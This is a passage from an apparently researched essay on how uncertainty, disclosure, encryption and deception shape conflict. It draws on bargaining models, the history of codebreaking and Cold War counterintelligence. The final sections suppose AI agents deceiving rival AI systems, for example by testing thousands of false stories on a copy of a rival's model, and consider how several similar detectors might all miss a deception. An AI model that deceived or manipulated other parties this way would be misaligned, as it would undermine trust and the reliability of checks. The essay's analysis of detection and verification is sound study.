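| 6 | 67% | 26 | 33% |
| 7 | 0% | 25 | 0% |

When learning its own strength costs more than 6.25, the receiver never does so and there is no war. Just below that cost, the receiver checks its strength about two thirds of the time. If it finds it is stronger than average, it usually refuses the offer, and the chance of war jumps to 33%.

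As learning becomes easier still, the receiver checks more often, which by itself would cause more wars. But the proposer expects a better-informed receiver, so it makes a more generous offer that fewer strong receivers refuse. The more generous offer has the larger effect, so the risk of war falls, though only to 17%. Whether easier learning makes war more or less likely therefore depends on how hard learning was to begin with.

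The pattern differs when uncertainty is large compared with the cost of war. With another of the paper's parameter sets, the risk of war rises from zero to 39% when learning first becomes worthwhile, climbs to 80% as learning gets cheaper, and then drops to 74%. The proposer sometimes gambles on a low offer. A receiver that has not checked its strength rejects the offer, but one that has checked may find that it is weak and accept, so secret learning prevents some wars.

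In this model, the receiver learns about itself and not about its rival, so the model is most relevant to AI that makes it cheaper for a state to test or simulate its own forces. Gibilisco and colleagues offer no data of their own, but they cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century artillery. It found that early uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict, and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced it. Because those demonstrations were public, they brought rival states' beliefs closer together, which secret tests would not have done.

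Repeated dealings between rivals give another reason to doubt that better inference steadily lowers the risk. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found that when two states meet only once, wars between states that both want peace should become a small share of conflicts as information improves. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that when states meet repeatedly, such wars can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misreading a rival's action approaches zero.

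A state does not know when its rival has misread it, so it may see the rival's retaliation as unprovoked and conclude that the rival is aggressive. More accurate observation can also make each error harder to correct. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is an aggressor, and that an aggressor would always look hostile. A hostile reading raises that estimate to 34% if the state misreads one peaceful act in ten as hostile, and to 98% if it misreads only one in a thousand.

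### Proving strength

In September 1862, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. Its commander, John Wilder, had already heard several exaggerated demands for surrender and had beaten off an attack. He refused to surrender without seeing the force against him. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) recounts that a Confederate general let Wilder ride along the lines and count the guns, after which Wilder surrendered without further fighting.

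The Confederates chose to show Wilder their strength in a way he could verify, rather than hide it or wait for him to discover it. A strong party should favor such disclosure because it leads to a better settlement. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when this kind of proof is available, weaker parties may have to disclose too.

Suppose B's strength entitles it to 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60, each equally likely, and B can prove the figure at no cost. If every type stays silent, A settles on the average, 40. The two strongest types would get more by disclosing their strength, so they do. The average among the silent types is then 30, so the type worth 40 discloses as well. That leaves an average of 25, so the type worth 30 discloses. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can treat silence as proof of weakness. This process, called unravelling, can remove all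 of A's uncertainty about B's strength without any improvement in A's ability to detect it.

It also solves the problem of secret arming. As Lindsey notes, Meirowitz and Sartori's model has a peaceful equilibrium if states can perfectly reveal their military capabilities. In the example above, B would arm, prove it and receive 60.

Unravelling requires A to be sure that B has proof to offer. If B might not know its own strength, it may be silent for that reason, so A cannot assume that every silent opponent is weak. The receiver in the secret-learning model might be silent for this reason.

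It can also fail when the proof helps A fight. Suppose B plans a surprise landing that would succeed 70% of the time if A did not know about it and 40% if A did. War again costs each side 10. If B reveals the plan and the two sides split the savings from peace equally, B gets 40. If B keeps the plan secret and fights, it expects 70 − 10 = 60. A could prevent the war by offering 60, but it does not know whether B has such a plan, and making that offer to every opponent may leave A worse off than risking war.

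Lindsey models this motive and finds that both strong and weak states may conceal their capabilities even when proving them would cost nothing. His model largely supplies the theory that Fearon found missing to explain cases like Japan's secrecy in 1904.

The model also implies that overestimating an enemy can lead to war. A state that guards against attacks its rival can't carry out is more exposed to the attacks its rival can carry out. In 1943, for example, the Allies tricked Germany into preparing for an invasion of Greece, which drew troops away from Sicily, the real target. This exposure may give even a weak rival a reason to fight, so a rival's willingness to fight is not good evidence that it is strong.

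Better modelling can still encourage disclosure, because a secret is worth less if the other side will probably discover it. In the landing example, if A has probability f of discovering the plan before the war, B earns 60 − 30f on average by keeping it secret and 40 by revealing it. B should disclose the plan once f is above two thirds, so A can learn it from B without discovering it first.

### Inspection that doubles as spying

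Arms control has the same difficulty. To show that its bases don't hold a weapon, a state has to reveal where the bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls this the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement must reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that it changes who would win a war.

The trade-off disappears when a state can check compliance from outside. If satellites already photograph a base, using the images to verify a treaty exposes nothing new. When outside observation is not enough, the trade-off depends largely on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the ability of both sides to see exactly what the monitoring collects. A fixed camera with limited resolution offers a lot of control. A human inspector offers less, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot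 check what he or she remembers.

Vaynman expects AI to make arms control agreements less likely overall. AI speeds up the analysis of monitoring data, but it can fail unexpectedly and can help cheaters spoof sensors. Her main concern is that a state may be unable to show what its algorithm has extracted from the data without revealing how the algorithm works, which is itself a secret. Her assessment is a forecast, since no agreement explicitly used AI for monitoring when she wrote.

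Physicists have looked for ways to limit what inspectors learn. In zero-knowledge warhead verification, an inspector confirms that two objects match without learning their design. One proposed method sends neutrons through a warhead onto a grid of detectors. The host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total. For example, if 1,200 neutrons should reach one detector and 3,000 another, the host preloads them with 3,800 and 2,000, and both finish at 5,000.

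The inspector sees only the final totals. A genuine warhead brings every detector's total to 5,000, apart from small random variations that carry no information about its shape, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. To stop the host from matching the preloads to a fake, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of preloaded detectors to the objects, one of which is a warhead already known to be genuine.

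This method separates the fact inspectors need from the facts the host has to protect. But the inspectors must first obtain a warhead they trust is genuine, and they still learn nothing about warheads the host has hidden elsewhere.

### Disclosure between AI systems

Sometimes B cannot prove its strength without also exposing a vulnerability. It could then reveal the secret only if A first commits to a particular agreement and to not using what it learns. In the landing example, A would promise to settle as if the plan were still secret, and B would then reveal the plan. B would get 70 and A 30, each 10 more than from war.

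Clifton and colleagues report a 2022 theorem by DiGiovanni and Clifton that agents who can disclose conditionally and make binding commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning that there is no other outcome everyone would prefer. Clifton and colleagues infer that if agents fail to disclose conditionally, disclosure or commitment must be infeasible. The theorem does not guarantee that agents will choose the efficient equilibrium.

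Human governments would find these commitments hard to make, because a general who has seen the landing plan cannot forget it, and no court could force A to leave the beach undefended. AI systems might have better options. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the information needed to reach a bargain. The systems could then make the bargain binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

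The copies would have to be isolated, because anyone who took one could use it to predict its owner's supposedly random choices. Each side would also need evidence that the copy matched the system its rival was running, much as warhead inspectors need to know that their reference warhead is genuine.

Clifton and colleagues describe three obstacles to transparency. Designing a more transparent system takes time, and an AI system that stopped to do so could fall behind a rival that did not. Early systems might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design successors. These two obstacles could disappear as capabilities improve. The third might remain, because a very complex system's willingness to fight may have no short description. A rival could then discover it only by simulating many possible crises, which would take a lot of computing power.

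They warn that partial progress could even be harmful, because agents whose commitments become somewhat more credible may make more threats, which could increase the losses from threats that are carried out. Disclosure also does not prevent two agents from committing to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

All of these schemes assume there is a reasonably clear fact to disclose. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. The systems are difficult to interpret, new abilities can appear suddenly as developers add data and computing power, and a war involving them would use weapons with no track record. Humans and AI systems may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein recommends investing in better measurement to reduce such disagreements. He would also cap increases in capability,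 because a bargain is hard to trust when one side's growing power is likely to change the terms.

Goldstein writes about a war between AI systems and humanity. Two AI systems might analyse evidence in more similar ways than an AI system and humans would, and they could test a copy of a system in thousands of simulated crises, which nobody can do with an army. But these tests would show only how the copy behaves in the crises the testers thought to simulate. If its behaviour in a real war would be very different, even a system that wanted to disclose its strength might be unable to prove it.

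## The historical record of codemakers and codebreakers

With modern encryption, a longer key adds far more work for the codebreaker than for the user. Large numbers of keys did not protect earlier codemakers, because codebreakers could usually avoid trying every key by looking for patterns. Many of those patterns came from the way people used a cipher.

### Letter counts and repeating keywords

A substitution cipher replaces every letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to do this, far too many to try by hand. In the ninth century al-Kindi, a scholar in Baghdad, described how to break the cipher without trying them all. Every language uses some letters much more than others, and each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces. About one letter in eight in ordinary English is an E, so if Q is the most common letter in a long coded message, it probably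 stands for E. Common pairs such as TH reveal more letters, and the codebreaker can guess the rest from partly decoded words.

Codemakers responded by using several alphabets in turn. In the sixteenth-century Vigenère cipher, a repeating keyword sets how far each letter moves along the alphabet. With the keyword LEMON, the first letter moves 11 places, the second 4 and the third 12, and the pattern starts again at the sixth letter. An E can turn into any of five letters, which makes the letter frequencies more even. The cipher had a reputation as unbreakable for about three centuries.

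The cipher's weakness was its repeating keyword. The keyword LEMON turns THE into ELQ whenever THE lines up with the start of the keyword. If ELQ appears three times in a message, with gaps of 20 and 35 letters, the keyword probably has five letters, because five divides both gaps. The codebreaker can then write the message in five columns. The cipher shifts every letter in a column by the same amount, so al-Kindi's letter counts work again within each column.

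The English mathematician Charles Babbage had solved the Vigenère cipher by the 1850s but never published his solution. Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, published one in 1863. Five years later, Lewis Carroll still called the cipher unbreakable.

### Enigma and its operators

The German Enigma machine used rotating wheels to change the alphabet after every letter. The pattern did not repeat for nearly 17,000 letters, and army messages were limited to about 250, so they were too short for Kasiski's method, which relies on the pattern repeating. The standard military version had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings.

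Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the Enigma machine's wiring in 1932 with the help of documents that a German official had sold to France. German operators chose a three-letter setting for each message and sent it twice at the start, in case of radio errors, so the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Rejewski used these relationships to write equations for the wiring.

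British codebreakers at Bletchley Park relied on other habits of Enigma operators. Some operators chose a girlfriend's initials or neighbouring keys for settings that were supposed to be random. John Herivel guessed that a hurried operator would send the day's first message with the wheels close to where he had left them when setting up the machine, which would reveal part of the day's key. From May 1940, this guess was one of the codebreakers' main methods of breaking Enigma.

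Weather reports and stock phrases also let the British guess what some messages said. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so an analyst could slide a guessed 20-letter phrase along the coded text and rule out about half of the wrong positions. The bombe, designed by Alan Turing and improved by Gordon Welchman, then tested the guess against about a million arrangements of the wheels. Enigma's plugboard swapped pairs of letters and could be wired in 150 trillion ways. The bombe did not have to try them all, because a wrong wheel position usually implied that one letter was swapped with two others at once, which was impossible.

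The lead changed hands during the war. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to the U-boats' Enigma machines, and Bletchley could read almost none of their messages until December, after British sailors had taken codebooks from a sinking submarine. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading a cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys, and continued to until mid-1943. German officers investigated Enigma's security several times and always concluded that it was sound. Skill at reading the enemy's messages evidently did not make either navy good at judging the security of its own.

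### Venona and the reused pads

Soviet diplomats and spies used the one-time pad, a cipher that Shannon proved unbreakable if nobody uses a key twice. In early 1942, with German armies near Moscow, the pads' printers duplicated thousands of pages. The US Army began studying the messages in February 1943, in a project later named Venona. One of its codebreakers, Richard Hallock, discovered that some trade messages shared key pages.

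A clerk first used a codebook to turn each Soviet message into digits, then added the key's digits one by one, dropping any tens. Suppose two messages, 4721 and 1590, both use the key 8356. They become 2077 and 9846. An analyst who subtracts the second from the first in the same way gets 3231, which is also the difference between the two original messages, because the key cancels out. The analyst can then guess a likely word in one message and check whether the other makes sense as a result.

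Turning these differences into words took years, because the analysts also had to reconstruct the codebook. By the time Venona ended in 1980, they had read about 3,000 messages, many only in part, out of several hundred thousand. Those messages exposed Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project. But about 99% of the traffic stayed secret, as one would expect from Shannon's proof. The clerks who used the duplicate pages may have followed every rule, since they could not have known that another office held the same page.

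### Publishing the cipher

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Civilian cryptographers put this into practice in the 1970s. The US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, so anyone could look for flaws in it. Around the same time, academics published the first public-key methods.

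DES had a 56-bit key, which gave it about 2,200 times fewer keys than Enigma had settings, but it resisted much better methods and machines for two decades. The best published mathematical attack needed trillions of blocks of text that the attacker already had in both original and encrypted form, so trying every key was more practical. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a DES key in 56 hours, and searching every key would have taken just over nine days. Users moved to Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, and later to AES, which has longer keys.

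The short key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a known weakness. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography, estimated that a $20 million machine could search all the keys in a day. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had wanted an even shorter key. But DES was also built to resist a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, which its designers at IBM had discovered in 1974 and agreed with the NSA to keep secret. Academics did not publish the attack until 1990, so secret research was about 16 years ahead of public research on this point.

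### Ways around the cipher

As ciphers improved, governments put more effort into getting messages without breaking the ciphers. The most successful known example began in 1970, when the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines. The company supplied secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to most others. The weakened machines' output looked random to customers, but American and German analysts could decode it quickly. More than 120 countries bought the company's products, though the Soviet Union and China never did.

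Iran became suspicious and arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992. Several other countries then suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately after his release. Iran was right to be suspicious but could not confirm this by inspecting the machines. The CIA kept its stake until 2018, and journalists revealed the operation in 2020.

Flawed software can expose messages too. Heartbleed, a bug that researchers disclosed in 2014, let anyone read pieces of a vulnerable web server's memory, which sometimes contained its private key. In 2012 an intruder changed a number in the random-number generator of Juniper Networks firewalls and could then decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper found the change three years later. Cryptographers had long suspected that the NSA had designed that type of generator with a back door, so the intruder may have exploited a weakness that the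 NSA intended for its own use.

Police have concentrated on endpoints, the devices where people write and read their messages. In 2020 French police infected phones from EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with criminals, and copied messages before the phones encrypted them. European police agencies later counted about 115 million conversations and more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, Anom, which distributed 12,000 devices and collected 27 million messages.

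Encrypted messages also leave records of who contacted whom, when and from where. "We kill people based on metadata," the former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014. In 2026 Canada's parliament considered Bill C-22, which could force companies to retain such records and weaken their encryption, according to TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption*.

### Did governments go dark?

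In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, warned that encryption was causing investigators to "go dark". US court figures support this warning for the content of messages. Encryption defeated 9 of about 3,600 authorised wiretaps in 2013 and more than 400 of about 3,200 in 2019. The true loss was probably larger, since investigators have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to be unreadable.

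Other claims were exaggerated. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted. Press reports put the real figure between 1,000 and 2,000.

People started carrying devices that record their movements, purchases and contacts. In 2011 the American law professor Peter Swire argued that governments were living in a golden age of surveillance. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, quotes the European Commission's figure that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. Investigators therefore seem to have much new material, but they could lose a lot of it if encryption covered more of it.

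Both sides are right because they make different comparisons. Governments almost certainly learn less than they would if nobody encrypted anything, but they probably learn more about most people than they did in 1990. The content of messages has become harder to get, because a telephone company could once wiretap almost any line, whereas police now often have to break into a phone or a whole service. Concealment therefore works much better for a careful person whom nobody has singled out than for someone a well-funded agency is already investigating.

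Governments were still asking for easier access in 2026. In June 2025 the European Commission set out a plan that could let police decrypt private data by the end of the decade, according to TechRadar's *The EU wants to decrypt your private data by 2030*. The Commission also promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption, with conclusions from an expert group by 2026. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026) said the roadmap was still being prepared in June 2026, and reported that 77% of 26,453 people surveyed considered encryption important for their private messages. EFF and more than 80 others signed a letter to the Commission objecting that no method of access can preserve security, because each one creates a new vulnerability.

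Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. This made their data easier to reach without anyone breaking a cipher. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that a tribunal later made the government admit that the order existed, and that a final hearing is expected in 2027.

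These campaigns are some evidence that police cannot read well-encrypted messages on their own, since otherwise they would have little reason to demand help. The campaigns are weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which might not share their best methods with the police.

### How well the pattern holds

Codebreakers usually led while codemakers relied on secret methods and careful users. Since the 1970s, codemakers have led in the mathematics but not in the security of the whole system. Both periods have exceptions. In the earlier one, Louis XIV's Great Cipher, whose method was secret, went unbroken for about two centuries. Historians know of nobody who broke SIGABA, an American rotor machine, while it was in service in the Second World War. The Vigenère cipher's method was public, yet nobody published a general solution for three centuries.

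Publishing a cipher therefore seems to help only if many capable people attack it and report what they find. Babbage did not report what he found, and neither did the makers of Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012. Flame used a Microsoft certificate that its makers had forged with an unpublished attack on MD5, an ageing function for checking that data is genuine. Academics had already shown that MD5 was unsafe, but a government apparently had a version of the attack that they lacked.

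Advanced AI agents should make some of these mistakes less often. They have no reason, for example, to choose a girlfriend's initials as a key. But Crypto AG's customers were exposed because they trusted equipment that someone else had built, and an AI agent also depends on chips and software that it may not have made. A capable agent could inspect its software far more thoroughly than Iran could inspect a cipher machine, but inspecting the chips would be harder. A rival with access to either could read the agent's plans before it encrypted them.

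### The secrets that have not come out

Several of the most important developments in this history stayed secret for decades.

| Secret | Year it began | Year it became widely known | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park's reading of Enigma | 1940 | 1974 | 34 |
| Venona | 1943 | 1995 | 52 |
| Crypto AG's real owners | 1970 | 2020 | 50 |
| A public-key method invented at the British agency GCHQ | 1973 | 1997 | 24 |
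| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |

The secrets in the table took about 35 years on average to come out, so a comparable secret from 2026 might stay hidden until around 2061. Even that is probably too early, because the table includes only secrets that have come out. It omits any ciphers that agencies are still secretly reading, as well as those they have failed to break, since they seldom announce such failures.

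A warning in December 2026 shows how little outsiders can tell about the state of codebreaking. The NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes their assurance that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on two newer standards, but independent cryptographers thought the attack required far too many resources to use. A US official told reporters that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

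The experts interviewed in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their view is reassuring about published research, but it is weaker evidence about what governments can do in secret. Users also cannot safely wait for better evidence, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to the NSA (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

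## The historical record of counterintelligence

A government that cannot break a rival's ciphers can try to recruit someone who sees the messages before encryption. Counterintelligence officers try to stop rivals from doing this by looking for the other side's agents. They also protect their own agents and run double agents, who appear to spy for one side while working for the other, to feed the rival false reports. The questions the rival sends a double agent also reveal what it doesn't know.

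### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states use to judge each other into signals and indices. A lying state can send a signal, such as a promise of peace, as easily as an honest one. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that indices, such as the number of tanks near a border, are hard to fake because doing so would require too great a sacrifice or because they are part of what the sender is.

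An index can lose its value once the other side learns that someone is reading it. Suppose a spy agency trusts volunteers who bring a real secret, because it thinks its rival would never give one away. Half of all volunteers are plants, and 80% of honest volunteers bring a real secret, compared with 10% of plants. About 89% of the volunteers who bring one are then honest. If the rival learns about the test, it can supply its plants with real secrets. When 60% of plants bring one, the share who are honest falls to 57%. When 80% do, the test no longer helps the agency tell honest volunteers from plants.

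The rival has to give up real secrets to defeat this test, so it may not defeat it every time. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) gives a similar reason why analysts could often predict changes in enemy policy from propaganda. A government uses its press to guide its own officials, and frequent false stories would mislead them too. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, still used the German press and radio to support two major deceptions, in 1941 and 1942.

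### British control of German agents

During the Second World War, the British security service, MI5, caught nearly every agent Germany sent to Britain and turned many of them into double agents. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX (a "double cross"), decided what these double agents would report.

The committee could often check whether the Germans believed a lie. British codebreakers read the hand ciphers of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, from December 1940 and its Enigma messages from December 1941. When a double agent's controller in Madrid radioed a report to Berlin, the British could read the controller's opinion of it. If the Germans began to doubt an agent, the committee could have him send true and valuable information. The decrypts also warned MI5 about new agents before they arrived. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* lists this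 feedback and control of all the key channels of information among seven reasons for Allied success in six operations.

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to expect the main attack near Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England and simulated it with radio traffic and dummy landing craft. Their most important double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who had convinced the Germans that he ran a network of 27 sub-agents, all imaginary. Early on 6 June he tried to warn Madrid of the landings, too late for the warning to help. The German operator was off the air, so the message arrived even later, and Garbo could blame the Germans for missing it. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion. Germany kept a large force near Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

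Whaley describes the plan as a set of nested deceptions. One story concealed the Allies' overall strategy, another their plans for crossing the Channel, and a third the importance of Normandy. If the Germans saw through one, the others could still mislead them.

German commanders already considered Calais the most likely target because it was the shortest crossing, so nobody can tell how much difference Garbo made. In Crawford's model of the same choice, lies work on opponents who reason only a few steps ahead. But the Germans also lacked good ways to check the story, because Britain controlled their spies and Allied fighters kept most of their reconnaissance aircraft away.

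The same trick worked against the British in the Netherlands. In March 1942 German counterintelligence captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's sabotage organisation, and made him keep transmitting. He left out his security check, a deliberate error that agents included in their messages to show they were free. London ignored the omission and sent more than 50 agents into German hands. MI5's skill at running double agents did not help SOE, a separate organisation, recognise that Lauwers was under German control.

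### The CIA's agents in Cuba and East Germany

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and revealed that many of the CIA's Cuban agents worked for Fidel Castro. Coffey (2012) puts the number at more than four dozen in *Castro's Secrets*, a review of a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell. Latell told MercoPress (2012) that Castro ran them personally and preferred impressionable teenagers without a university education.

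Cuba turned some agents after the CIA had recruited them and planted others for the CIA to recruit. One defector said that when the Cubans learned which Latin American a CIA officer wanted to recruit, they recruited that person first. The double agents also gathered information. By Latell's account, one pretended to be willing to assassinate Castro and asked for proof of high-level American support. The CIA sent the head of its Cuban operations to meet him, which confirmed to Castro that the Kennedy administration wanted Castro dead.

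After Aspillaga's defection, Cuban television showed film of CIA officers and their agents at secret drop sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* reported that the programmes described deceptions lasting as long as 20 years. US officials replied that Cuba was trying to distract from the defection and its problems at home. The defectors and the Cuban government both had reasons to exaggerate, but the film is hard to dismiss. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* quotes Robert Gates, a former CIA director, admitting that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped the agency.

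Because Cuba controlled all of these doubles, four dozen who agreed with each other provided no more evidence than one. A genuine agent might even have looked suspicious, because his reports would have contradicted everyone else's.

East Germany's spy chief, Markus Wolf, identified a CIA officer who was working from West Germany to recruit East Germans, then sent him double agents. Wolf later claimed that by the late 1980s East Germany controlled every CIA agent in the country. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, counted nearly 100 false agents in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. Wolf had reason to boast and Fischer had once sued the agency, but Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, confirmed the failure. Fischer's description of US intelligence as "deaf, dumb, and blind" probably goes too far, since the United States also had satellites and intercepted messages.

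Controlling the CIA's agents did not protect Cuba's operations abroad. Coffey notes that Castro's attempts to spread revolution across Latin America in the 1960s failed, and that CIA intelligence helped defeat a Cuban-backed insurrection in Venezuela.

### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in April 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994). The newspaper's *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* says his betrayals led to the deaths of at least 10 sources and compromised more than 100 operations. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

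The CIA soon noticed that it was losing its Soviet agents, but a broken cipher or a hidden microphone could also have explained the losses. In 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer, offered to reveal how the KGB had caught them. CIA officers had assumed that the KGB would never use one of its own staff as bait, so they took his job as evidence that he was honest. But the KGB had sent him, and Fischer thinks it did so to protect Ames. The CIA paid Zhomov an estimated $1 million.

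Ames's spending and bank deposits eventually exposed him. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and in 1992 a CIA investigator compared the dates of his deposits with the dates of his CIA-approved lunches with a Soviet diplomat. Ames had often deposited thousands of dollars soon after a lunch. He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, but although he could prepare his answers for an examiner, the bank kept its own record of his deposits.

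An intelligence agency can correctly detect deception and still fail to act on it. According to the Free Beacon, the CIA admitted in 1995 that it had issued 35 reports based on double agents and 60 from sources it suspected Moscow controlled. Fischer says the agency kept handling agents it knew were false, partly to hide the loss of its real ones.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow from 1979 to 2001, with long breaks. He never gave his handlers his name, so they could not reveal it. He also searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former KGB officer about $7 million for a file, which contained a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints.

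### Angleton's mole hunt

The CIA was slow to suspect its own staff in the 1980s, partly in reaction to its earlier excessive suspicion. James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had been a friend of Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was secretly a Soviet agent. In 1961 a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, told the CIA that it had a mole (a hostile agent on its staff). He also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

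Angleton believed Golitsyn. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn, the contradiction made Nosenko look like one of the fake defectors Golitsyn had predicted, and so seemed to confirm Golitsyn's warning. The CIA imprisoned Nosenko for more than three years without trial, then decided he was genuine and hired him as a consultant. The mole hunt found no mole, but it damaged the careers of several loyal officers and led the CIA to turn away Soviet volunteers who may have been genuine.

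After Angleton's dismissal, the CIA became less suspicious of its own officers. The Free Beacon reports that many officers in the 1970s dismissed questions about colleagues' loyalty as "sickthink". Yet Cuba had been turning CIA agents into double agents since the 1960s, when Angleton still ran counterintelligence, so his suspicion had not protected the agency either. An agency that is bad at telling spies from loyal officers can catch more spies by becoming more suspicious, but it will also accuse more innocent people. It needs better evidence to reduce both kinds of error.

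### Whaley's count of surprises and deceptions

Individual cases can't show how often deception works. Whaley tried to find out by listing every case he knew of in which a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968 began with strategic surprise or deception. He found 68 cases in 16 wars, 40 of them in the Second World War.

| | Victim surprised | Victim not surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker used deception | 50 | 7 |
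| Attacker did not use deception | 11 | Not counted |

Victims were surprised in 88% of the deceptions. Whaley concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception. Even the British, who often fooled Germany, continued to believe in Hitler's plan to invade Britain for more than a year after he cancelled it.

The missing number in the table makes it impossible to calculate how much deception added, because that depends on how often attackers achieved surprise without deception. Whaley also collected 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception. If those were the only such operations, attackers would have achieved surprise in 17% of operations without deception, but the 53 were examples and not a full count.

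Whaley's method may also have inflated the 88%. Only six of his cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. He found others by looking closely for hints of deception wherever a source reported surprise, so he was less likely to notice deceptions that failed. If he missed 43 failures, the true success rate would be 50%. He also finished before Britain and the United States began opening their secret files on wartime deception.

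One of Whaley's findings depends less on these numbers. In every case he studied, the victims had received some fairly specific warning, so secrecy had never been complete, but misleading reports and their own expectations could still keep them from acting on the warning. Whaley also believed that surprise without deception was becoming rarer because intelligence was improving faster than secrecy, while surprise with deception was becoming more common. He called this an expectation because he had no count of all battles. If he was right, attackers turned from secrecy to deception partly because intelligence had improved.

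Analysts who spotted dummy tanks usually just removed them from their maps. Whaley suggested plotting the dummies separately instead, because the pattern might reveal what the enemy wanted them to believe, and so what it was planning. He found no case of intelligence analysts reporting fakes for this purpose.

### What exposed the deceptions

| Deception | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
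| British control of German agents | 1940–1945 | Nothing during the war |
| German control of SOE's Dutch agents | 1942–1943 | Two captured agents escaped |
| Cuban doubles | Up to 20 years | A defector |
| Ames | Nearly 9 years | Bank records |
| Hanssen | About 22 years, with breaks | A file from a former KGB officer |

General skill does not explain this record well, since the same governments both deceived others and were deceived. Successful deceivers usually knew what their opponents believed, or at least how those opponents chose whom to trust. Governments uncovered deception when they got evidence that the deceiver did not control, often from a defector. As with codebreaking, the record leaves out the cases that nobody discovered.

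AI systems might be able to study an opponent's reasoning much more closely than human intelligence services could. An agent with a copy of its rival's model could try thousands of false stories on the copy and use the one it accepted most readily. The Twenty Committee could try each story only once and had to wait for the Germans to react. A finder with a copy of the hider's model could also test it, and might be able to examine its internal workings, which no investigator could do with Ames.

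Independent channels would matter as much between AI systems as between states, but they might be harder to recognise. Several detectors trained on similar data could all miss the same deception, and their agreement would then be little better as evidence than the agreement among the CIA's Cuban agents. Payment records or measurements of electricity use would be better checks, provided that the hider could not alter them.

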